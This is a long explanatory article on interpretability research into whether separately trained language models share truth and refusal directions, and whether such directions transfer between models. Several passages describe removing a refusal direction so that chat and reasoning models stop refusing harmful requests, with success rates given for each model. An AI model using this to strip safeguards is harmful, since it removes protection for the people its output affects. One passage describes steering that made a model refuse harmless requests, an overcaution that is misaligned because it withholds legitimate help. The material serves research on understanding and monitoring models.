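# Rediscovered and transferred directions: two kinds of evidence that language models share representations

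## What it would mean for two models to share a direction

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, have found that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. For example, there appears to be a direction for whether a statement is true and another for whether the model is about to refuse a request. Researchers have found such directions in one model after another by repeating the same procedure, and they have also taken a direction from one model and used it in another. Both results are evidence that separately built models represent the world in similar ways, but they support different conclusions.

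### Activations and directions

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. The model's designers choose its width, the number of coordinates in the vector, which is usually a few thousand.

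A direction is a vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The underlying idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* as the view that models represent features of their input as directions in a high-dimensional space. They doubt that this holds for every feature, but the evidence for particular concepts is fairly good. Most of that evidence comes from using directions in one of two ways.

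A probe is a direction used to read a concept from a model's activations. Its dot product with an activation (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) gives a score that is high if the concept is present and low if it is absent. Researchers can also add a direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. The same vector can serve both purposes, though not always equally well.

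### Rediscovery and transfer

Rediscovery means running the same method separately on each model, using labelled examples. For refusal, the standard case is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which tested 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters on harmful and harmless instructions. For each model, the paper took the difference in means, which is the average activation on the harmful instructions minus the average on the harmless ones. It found a single direction that governed refusal in every model. Adding that direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list the physical benefits of yoga on the ground that the information could be dangerous.

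Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did something similar for truth in the LLaMA-2 family, using simple factual statements, such as that a certain city is in a certain country. The direction from the average false statement to the average true one separated true from false statements in the larger models, and pushing activations along it could make a model treat a false statement as true. They also use the word "transfer", for applying a probe to a new set of statements in the same model. Neither study applied anything learned in one model to another.

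From here on, transfer means taking a probe, vector or dictionary learned in one model, the source, and using it in another, the target. Researchers can then compare the transferred direction with the native direction, which they find from the target's own activations. Transfer between unrelated models requires a map, a function (usually linear) that turns one model's activations into the other's. Researchers fit the map by running the same anchor texts, which have no concept labels, through both models.

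In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) used 600 unlabelled sentences as anchors to transfer probes between six models from four families. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common falsehoods, transferred truth probes reached 0.82, while native probes of the same kind reached about 0.87. Retention, the share of the native probes' above-chance performance that the transferred probes kept, was 0.32 out of 0.37, or about 86%.

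For refusal, the nearest equivalent is a probe for harmful requests. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1-8B and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens by a recurrent update instead of attention. The transferred probe and Falcon-Mamba's native probe were both nearly perfect on easy prompts. When they held out the hardest category of test prompts, the native probe fell to 0.78 and the transferred one to 0.75.

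### Why the raw vectors cannot be compared

We can't test whether two models share a refusal direction by finding the vector in each and checking whether the two are the same. The first obstacle is that models can differ in width, and vectors with different numbers of coordinates have no dot product. Among the models Alpman and Altun tested, the residual stream has 2,560 coordinates in Qwen3-4B, 3,840 in Gemma-4-12B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

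Having the same width does not make two models' directions much easier to compare. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B both have 2,560 coordinates, so we can compute the cosine between a direction from one and a direction from the other (1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular, −1 if opposed). But the hundredth coordinate in Qwen has no particular relation to the hundredth in Gemma, because the choice of axes is arbitrary. A model small enough to work through by hand shows this.

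Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates. A text with some concept produces the activation (3,1), and a text without it produces (1,1). The difference is (2,0), so the concept direction is (1,0). A later layer weights the two coordinates by (2,5), so its input is 11 for the first text and 7 for the second.

We can rotate the whole stream by 90 degrees, which turns any vector (x,y) into (−y,x), and rotate the weights the same way to compensate.

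| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, text with the concept | (3,1) | (−1,3) |
| Activation, text without it | (1,1) | (−1,1) |
| Concept direction | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| Reading weights of the later layer | (2,5) | (−5,2) |
| Input the later layer receives | 11 and 7 | 11 and 7 |
| Scores from the probe (1,0) | 3 and 1 | −1 and −1 |

The later layer receives the same inputs as before, so the model gives the same answers to every prompt. But the concept vector has changed from (1,0) to (0,1), and the cosine between the two is 0. These are the same model written in different coordinates, yet someone who compared the vectors directly would conclude that the models had nothing in common.

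The old probe fails in the rotated model as well, because it gives both texts a score of −1 and so doesn't distinguish them. Steering with the old vector also fails. Adding (1,0) to the original model raises the later layer's input by 2, and so does adding (0,1) to the rotated one. Adding the unrotated vector (1,0) to the rotated model lowers the input by 5, which is a larger change in the opposite direction.

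Something like this happens in real models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes an experiment on language models that were each trained separately on a single language. The experiment took activations carrying a fact from an English model and inserted them into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models. Inserted unchanged, the vector sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. The proposed explanation is that the models' axes don't match. Applying a single orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) recovered most of the effect of inserting the target model's own activations.

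Two models of different widths could also compute the same function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the argument to rectangular matrices, which widen the residual stream without changing the model's function.

### What the argument assumes about normalisation

Most parts of a transformer read from or write to the residual stream only through weight matrices, which can compensate for a rotation as the reading weights did above. The exception is normalisation, which rescales the stream between blocks, because it acts on the vector directly.

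Rotation is compatible with RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, because RMSNorm divides the vector by its length, up to a constant, and rotating the vector doesn't change its length. For example, (3,1) and (−1,3) both have length √10. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for transformers with RMSNorm. If you multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by an orthogonal matrix, and every matrix that reads from it by the transpose, from the input embedding to the final output, the network computes exactly the same function. The orthogonal matrix has to be the same throughout because each layer adds its output to everything the earlier layers wrote.

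Many versions of RMSNorm also have a learned scale for each coordinate. A scale that doubles only the first coordinate would stretch the concept in the original toy model but something else in the rotated one. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that multiplying the scales into the next layer's weights before rotating fixes this.

LayerNorm, an older form, is harder to rotate because it first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. In the toy example, subtracting the average turns (3,1) into (1,−1), which rotates to (1,1). Rotating first gives (−1,3), and subtracting the average then gives (−2,2), which points in a different direction. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, which produces an equivalent RMSNorm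 model that can be rotated freely.

The invariance also holds in practice, despite rounding errors. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a trained model of 200 million parameters that used RMSNorm with a single scale. The model's prediction loss changed by much less than it differs between training runs with different random seeds.

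However, the same work also found that the coordinates of trained models are not interchangeable. In a typical layer of a comparable model with standard LayerNorm, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the axes were random. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each parameter. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that coordinates no longer stand out in this way when models are trained with plain gradient descent.

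This makes the word "arbitrary" slightly too strong, but the direct comparison still fails. Even if large features tend to line up with some axis, the same feature can line up with different axes in the two models. The 90-degree rotation above maps axes onto axes, so this tendency cannot rule it out.

A fine-tuned model, by contrast, starts from its base model's weights and so begins with the same axes. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) could therefore copy a truth probe from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B into the instruction-tuned version without a map. The copied probe classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the instruction-tuned version itself.

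### Four claims

"The two models share a direction" can mean at least four things. Each is a stronger claim than the one before it and is true only if the earlier ones are.

1. The recipe works in both models. Run separately on each, it produces a direction that passes the same test.
2. Both models carry the information in linearly readable form. Each has a direction that tracks the concept itself, including on texts unlike the examples used to find it.
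3. The two directions correspond under a map fitted without concept labels. The map carries the direction in one model onto its counterpart in the other.
4. The directions play the same causal role in both. Pushing each model along its member of the matched pair changes what the model does in the same way.

The rotated toy model and its original satisfy all four, even though the cosine between their vectors is 0. So a low cosine between raw vectors from unrelated models is not evidence against any of the four.

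Claim 1 does not imply claim 2, because a recipe can succeed by picking up something that merely accompanies the concept. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate cleanly along one direction, and that "x is smaller than y" statements separate just as cleanly along the opposite one. The recipe works on either set, but a probe built from the first would label the second backwards, so the direction it finds does not represent truth in general. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets separate along a common direction. Both models pass the test on the "larger" statements, which is enough for claim 1, but only the 70B model's direction looks like a candidate for claim 2.

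Claim 3 brings in the rest of the representation. Two models could each have a good truth direction but arrange it differently relative to everything else they encode. A map fitted on neutral text aligns the two spaces using that other material. If the map then takes one model's truth direction to the other's, the direction occupies a matching place in both. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) state in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a direction can survive transfer only if the two models' own directions for the concept line up under the map, at least in part. They add that a successful transfer shows what the direction does in the target model, not that the two representations are identical.

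Claim 3 has a condition about labels because a flexible map fitted on texts that contrast the concept with its absence may learn that contrast and build the target's own direction from it. Bosco and Srinivasan make this point and therefore use a rigid rotation, which has much less freedom. But they fitted the rotation on harmful and harmless prompts, so the contrast was still in the fitting data. As a control, they also fitted it on deliberately mismatched prompt pairs, and the transferred probe's AUROC dropped to 0.33, below chance. This shows that correct pairing matters, but the texts still contained the concept, so their result supports claim 3 less strongly than one with neutral anchors would.

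Claim 4 needs its own test because information can be readable in a model without driving its behaviour. In each of three models, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe for truth shifted the model's preference between true and false answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did, with the side effects on unrelated text held equal. A probe could correspond well across two models and still steer both poorly. Arditi and colleagues intervened on refusal directions in 13 models, so they have causal evidence, but they tested each model's own direction and did not match it to another model's.

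### The hypotheses at stake

Two broader ideas make these claims interesting. Strong universality, which Chen and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Li and co-authors, predicts that good models learn the same representations of the data. Chen and colleagues think it unlikely to hold for every feature, and their own results support a weaker form in which models of different sizes trained on the same data share some features. The second idea is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, summarise it roughly as follows: as models become more capable, their representations move closer to a single statistical picture of the world, even if the models differ in design, training data, or whether they handle text or images. Strong universality would lead us to expect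 claim 3 to hold for any concept we tested, while claims 1 and 2 could hold under much weaker assumptions.

Many direct tests of the Platonic hypothesis compare neighbourhoods, meaning which items each model places close together. You and colleagues find that models agree much better on which items are neighbours than on exact distances. Rotating a model's activations leaves their neighbourhoods unchanged. In the toy example, the two activations are a distance of 2 apart in both versions of the model, but no probe carries over from one version to the other without adjustment. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish similarity, where two representations have the same neighbourhoods, from alignment, where they also have the same coordinates and a probe works in both without refitting. They trained small transformers on pairs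 of artificial languages with shared deep structure and different surface rules. Similarity appeared even between networks that had each seen only one of the languages. In a network trained on both, alignment between the languages depended on having enough training sentences that mixed the two.

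## Finding a direction afresh in each model

Rediscovery avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates because nothing passes from one model to another. For refusal, most studies follow the method of Arditi and colleagues, often with changes that affect the results.

### The recipe

The method starts with two sets of prompts that differ in the concept being studied. Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from four existing test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They used 128 of each to compute candidate directions and another 32 of each to choose among those directions.

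They ran every prompt through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer, at several token positions just after the user's instruction. A chat model's template inserts a few tokens there to close the user's turn and open the reply. At these positions the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything.

For each layer and position, they computed the difference in means, r = μ − ν, where μ is the average activation for the harmful prompts and ν the average for the harmless ones. Variation unrelated to the label tends to average out, leaving the systematic differences between the two sets, which may include more than the intended concept.

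A model with 32 layers and five template tokens yields 160 candidate vectors this way. To choose one, the researchers tried each on the validation prompts. They looked for a vector that made the model refuse harmless requests when they added it and stop refusing harmful requests when they removed it, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Removing a direction means subtracting the activation's component along it. If r̂ is the vector scaled to length 1, an activation x becomes x − (r̂·x)r̂. In the first toy model above, the concept direction was (1,0). Removing it turns both (3,1) and (1,1) into (0,1), so the later layer now receives the same activation whether or not the text contains the concept.

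The last step is to test the chosen vector on new prompts, in this case 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Only some parts of the recipe are the same in every model.

| Step | Same in every model | Different in each model |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | The texts and their labels | The chat template around them |
| Recording activations | The rule for where to look | The number of layers and template tokens |
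| Difference in means | The formula | The vectors it produces |
| Selection | The criterion | The winning layer and position |
| Test | The test prompts and the scoring | The strength of the intervention |

The strength of the added vector can differ greatly between models. Arditi and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, the distance between the two averages. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) scaled their vectors to length 1 and searched for the smallest multiple that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts without refusing too many benign ones. They chose 100 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B.

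Studies also differ in what they label. Some contrast harmful requests with harmless ones, and others contrast requests the model refused with requests it answered. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, computed both kinds of direction in five models. The cosine between a model's two directions ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, so the choice of label changes the direction somewhat.

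### Refusal in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The Qwen and Yi models learned to refuse through fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models through preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of two replies is better.

The researchers scored the replies by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and by having a separate model judge whether each reply was safe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and usually answered the harmless ones. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues conclude that in each model this one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

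This is a strong version of claim 1, that the recipe works in every model, because to pass the test a direction had to change the model's behaviour, not just separate the two sets of prompts.

### The difference in means for truth

The refusal study took the difference-in-means method from earlier work, including the study of truth by Marks and Tegmark, who call the result the mass-mean direction. Marks and Tegmark preferred this method to logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, because logistic regression can find a direction that separates the examples well but differs from the one the model uses to represent the concept.

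For example, suppose an activation shifts by (1,0) if a statement is true and by (−1,0) if it is false. An unrelated feature of the statement, perhaps its topic, also shifts the activation by either (1,1) or (−1,−1).

| | Activation | Score from (2,0) | Score from (1,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, topic A | (2,1) | 4 | 1 |
| True, topic B | (0,−1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, topic A | (0,1) | 0 | −1 |
| False, topic B | (−2,−1) | −4 | −1 |

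The average true activation is (1,0) and the average false one is (−1,0), so the difference in means is (2,0). This is the direction of truth in the example, but it makes an imperfect probe, because a true statement about topic B and a false one about topic A get the same score. Logistic regression would converge on (1,−1), which separates true from false statements perfectly because the topic doesn't affect the score.

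The difference in means works better for steering. Adding (2,0) to either false activation gives exactly the true activation for the same topic, which no multiple of (1,−1) does.

Marks and Tegmark found a difference of this kind in real models. They gave LLaMA-2 statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each followed by a request to label it true or false, and shifted the activations along directions they had learned from statements about cities. A score of 0 meant that the shift had no effect, and a score of 1 meant that it made the model label false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction 0.77, although the two were about equally accurate as probes. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

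They chose the layer and position differently from the refusal study. They took a prompt ending in a false statement, for example that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from a prompt that said Toronto instead, to see which replacements changed the model's answer. One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement and its full stop, and they looked for a truth direction there.

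### A second truth direction

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this in *Truth is Universal* (2024) with a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, g, separates true from false statements in general. The other, p, separates them in opposite ways depending on whether the statement is negated.

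If the two directions are perpendicular, the arithmetic is short. Going from false to true moves an affirmative statement along g + p and a negated one along g − p. A probe built from affirmative statements therefore points along g + p. Its dot product with g − p is |g|² − |p|², and the sign of this number decides what happens on negated statements:

- If g is longer than p, the probe still ranks true statements above false ones.
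- If they are equally long, the probe cannot separate true from false.
- If p is longer, the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

The published abstract of *Truth is Universal* reports the subspace in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and 94% accuracy for a classifier that used the general direction to tell true statements from false ones. A reply to a question about the paper's summary on the Alignment Forum acknowledged that the general direction might itself be a combination of other features.

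*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) later showed that the balance between the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B depends on the layer. At layer 7, the negation-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which the earlier study had analysed, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more of the variation than the negation-dependent one.

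The probes behaved as expected from the arithmetic. From layer 4 onwards, those trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on similar statements. On the negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

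Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is probably a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. Statements about cities and their negations separated along opposite directions in early layers, perpendicular directions further on, and aligned directions in later layers.

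This is a problem for any version of the recipe that chooses a layer by probe accuracy on statements like those in the training set. Every layer from the fourth onwards would score highly, including those where the probe gives the wrong answer when "not" is added to a statement.

### How truth directions depend on the model and the prompt

Results vary between models as well as between layers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level.

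| Model | Topics on which the probes generalised |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

They tried four types of probe, including a small neural network, and the choice made almost no difference in the more capable models. They infer that the failures come from the models and not from the probing method. To check that the probes were not creating the truth direction themselves, they also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model.

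Some of this variation between models may come from the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues used a single layer in each model, where the gap between true and false statements was largest relative to the spread within each group. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, that was layer 12. At the same layer in the instruction-tuned version, Poulis and colleagues found the two truth directions still evenly balanced. A deeper layer might have given better results on the two topics that failed. The choice of layer would not easily explain the results for Llama-2-7B, where no layer clearly separated true from false statements except in the Spanish translations.

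The direction a probe finds also depends on the wording of the prompt and the type of statement. Poulis and colleagues compared probes on bare statements with probes on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions in the same model were almost perpendicular at some layers. A probe trained to judge whether a count over two cities was right reached only 0.57 on counts over five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. So even when the recipe works in many models, it finds a truth direction in each for only a particular kind of sentence.

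### Refusal in later models

The original refusal result was for models that answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought and may decide to refuse at any point in it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four of these models, generating several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers to the same prompt in general, so part of the decision came after the prompt.

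They then computed refusal directions, averaging the activations either over the last tokens of the prompt or over the whole chain of thought. Removing the direction reduced refusals in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered the models' performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. Either the direction is more entangled with other abilities in these models, or refusal depends on more than one direction.

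One of the four was GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, retested it on a varied set of held-out requests and counted a refusal as reversed only if the new answer was coherent. Removing the standard direction, taken from the end of the prompt, reversed 4% of refusals. Removing a direction taken from the last token of the chain of thought reversed none. Removing a third, averaged over the chain of thought, ended 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

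The results were also uneven in three models that answer directly. On one set of harmful requests, removing the direction reduced the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama it also reduced accuracy on a set of moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%. The other two models showed no such loss. In Llama, the same method had apparently found a direction that the model also uses for moral judgement.

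The outcome can depend on how researchers remove the direction. Reblitz-Richardson eliminated refusals in OLMo-3 with one method. Removing the same direction with another method changed the model's decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, and 33 of those changes were from answering to refusing. Five random directions changed no decisions. The direction clearly affects the decision, but removing it eliminated refusals in only one of the two experiments.

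### More than one kind of refusal

Models also decline requests because they lack information or cannot do the task. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and similar behaviour. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

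*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared knowledge-based and safety-based refusals in six models, using 213 matched sets of prompts. At every layer, activations for the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than activations for the matched control prompts were.

However, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, the model refused more harmful requests and more benign ones, at similar rates for every direction. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details. Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect. Refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the model still declined about 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

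To find out why, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary. Many refusal features appeared in several categories, while others were specific to particular topics or styles. This would explain how geometrically different directions can have such similar effects. It also means that the original method, which pools many kinds of harmful request, finds one useful vector from a larger set.

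### Prediction and control in five models

Gupta and colleagues applied the recipe to models that can act through tools, such as by placing a trade or retrieving a patient's record. They wanted to know why models often use a tool to carry out a request that they refuse in conversation. In each of five models, they found a refusal direction from ordinary chat prompts and measured how strongly activations pointed along it when tools were available. In every model, weak activation along this direction predicted an unsafe tool call. They then tried removing and adding the direction on chat prompts.

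| Model | AUROC for predicting unsafe tool calls | Refusal of harmful requests, before and after removal | Refusal of benign requests, before and after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R 7B | 0.77 | 68% → 33% | 0% → 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 49% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 71% → 59% | 1% → 24% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.81 | 78% → 94% | 0% → 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 66% → 100% | 0% → 1% |

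Half of Command-R's outputs after the addition were degenerate. Removing the original direction from Gemma also produced degenerate text, so the researchers had to adjust the direction first. Still, the differences between models are unlikely to be noise, because removing a random direction changed the refusal rate by no more than two percentage points in any model. In Qwen, adding the direction and removing it both increased refusals, so the two operations do not have opposite effects there.

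These results do not refute the original study, because Gupta and colleagues changed the selection step. They chose the layer where the difference in means was longest, without first testing what each candidate did to the model's behaviour. Afterwards they applied one of the original checks, which measures how much removing the direction changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Only Command-R's direction passed, and Command-R also showed the largest fall in refusals. Some other layers in the range they searched would have passed in Qwen and Llama, but none would have in Mistral or Gemma.

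So using the full selection procedure might well have made the causal results more consistent, at least in some of the models. The procedure wasn't necessary for prediction, since even directions that failed the check separated safe tool calls from unsafe ones fairly well.

### Directions are easier to read than to steer with

Across these studies, the recipe more reliably finds a direction that researchers can read than one that plays the same causal role in every model. This is expected because a probe only has to track the labels, while steering works only if later layers also respond to the direction in the right way. That response can vary between models that carry the same information.

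In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a direction for harmfulness along which the averages for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart. Yet removing any of the three refusal directions had little effect on refusals unless it also made the model's text incoherent.

The evidence on truth directions is similar. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe of the kind introduced in *Truth is Universal*, in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The features closest to the probe's direction overlapped by only about 12% with those that mattered most to the model's output. Removing features that were in both groups changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features only in the first group and 1% for random features.

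*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B suppressed the correct answer. Removing the direction of a truth probe restored the correct answer on none of them, while removing a direction tied to the false answer restored it on 11. The probe's best accuracy was 77%, but it was only about 61% accurate in the layers where the intervention took place, so the failure to restore any answers is less surprising and is weaker evidence than the Gemma result.

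The most general directions are not necessarily the best for steering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared a truth direction shared across several domains with directions specific to each domain, in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the specific directions steered the model substantially better, although the one for sycophancy did worse than the general direction. The paper suggests that a universal direction may be enough to monitor a model but not to change what it does.

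Conversely, a poor probe occasionally steers well. Marks and Tegmark built a direction from text unrelated to facts, by contrasting likely final words with unlikely ones. As a truth probe, it did worse than chance on some sets of statements. But in the experiment with Spanish words, it scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.77 for the direction learned from true and false statements about cities. They suggest this is because true translations also tend to be likely text, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer.

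## What repeated success with one recipe leaves undecided

Arditi and colleagues used one recipe to find a working refusal direction in all 13 models they tested. This is strong evidence that the models share a representation of refusal only if the recipe would often fail in models that didn't share one.

### How often the recipe would succeed anyway

The difference in means always returns a vector, because two averages of real activations are never exactly equal. If there are enough coordinates, the vector will separate the texts used to compute it even when the labels are meaningless. Suppose activations are pure noise, with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, and we label 128 texts "harmful" and another 128 "harmless" at random. Each text makes up 1/128 of its group's average, so its score along the difference in means includes its own squared length divided by 128, or about 32.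 Scores will cluster around 32 in one group and −32 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 8 within each group. The groups separate almost perfectly, but new texts would score around 0 whatever their label.

Testing on new prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, solves this problem, but new harmful and harmless prompts from the same collections differ from each other in the same ways as the old ones. If the harmful prompts are usually shorter, for example, and the model encodes length, the direction may separate new prompts by length. As a probe, the recipe succeeds whenever the two sets of texts differ in something that each model encodes linearly, and language models encode many features of their input.

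Suppose, for illustration, that the recipe succeeds in a given model with probability 0.95 if the models share a representation and 0.90 if they don't. Each success then multiplies the odds that they share one by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the results are independent, 13 successes multiply the odds by (0.95/0.90)¹³, or about 2. That would raise someone's confidence from 50% to only about 67%.

| Chance of success if shared | Chance of success if not shared | Results | Odds of sharing multiplied by |
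|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 13 successes | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 successes | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 13 successes, 1 failure | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 1 success | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 13 successes | about 4,200 |

The 13 models came from five families, and all received the same prompts. If models from the same family always succeed or fail together, there are only five independent results, which add very little evidence. A harder test would add much more than additional models would. One success on a test that models without a shared representation would fail half the time provides almost as much evidence as 13 successes on the easy one.

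So the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the 0.90, the chance that the recipe works without a shared representation. The recipe could work without one in several ways.

### Cues in the wording of the prompts

Researchers usually give every model the same prompts, so any wording that gives away the label is available to all of them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were at least 98% accurate in every model. But a naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the same task.

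To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping the grammar the same. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. In the three models they tested this way, the probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the harmless versions, the probes correctly labelled 83 to 100% of them harmless. The probes were responding largely to the phrasing common in collections of harmful prompts.

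The probes also failed in the same way on all seven models. When Wang and colleagues tested them on two other collections of harmful prompts, the probes caught at most 43% of the prompts, and in some models fewer than 1%. The first test alone would have shown seven successes out of seven. The probes had learned something easier than harmfulness, although the models themselves could recognise harm. When asked directly, three of the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of prompts correctly.

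These results don't fully apply to the refusal study. Wang and colleagues used a different type of probe, mostly at the last layer, and did no steering. Arditi and colleagues also tested their directions by steering, and a direction that captured only phrasing would probably fail that test. Wording cues are therefore a bigger problem for claims that rest only on probes.

Garg (2026) proposes a way to measure the problem in *How High Is 0.6?*. He trained ordinary classifiers on the same examples as several published probes, but gave them only short runs of words and characters from the text. He calls their score the floor. A probe is evidence of something beyond the wording only if it scores above that floor.

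Some published probes are little or no more accurate than predictions from the wording alone. One earlier study trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The wording alone gave 0.92 to 0.98, because language models wrote the conversations while playing users with those attributes and left many clues in the text. The same probes would probably succeed in 13 other models, but that wouldn't show whether any of them represents its user. Garg notes that his result doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks such a representation, only that these accuracies can't establish one.

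Wording alone mostly fails to explain the results for truth. Garg's classifier, which used only wording, had an accuracy of 0.46 on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, slightly below chance, and 0.53 on statements about companies. The clear exceptions were the number comparisons, where it reached 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". Garg also trained the classifier on one set of statements and tested it on another, as Marks and Tegmark had done with their probes on LLaMA-2.

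| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
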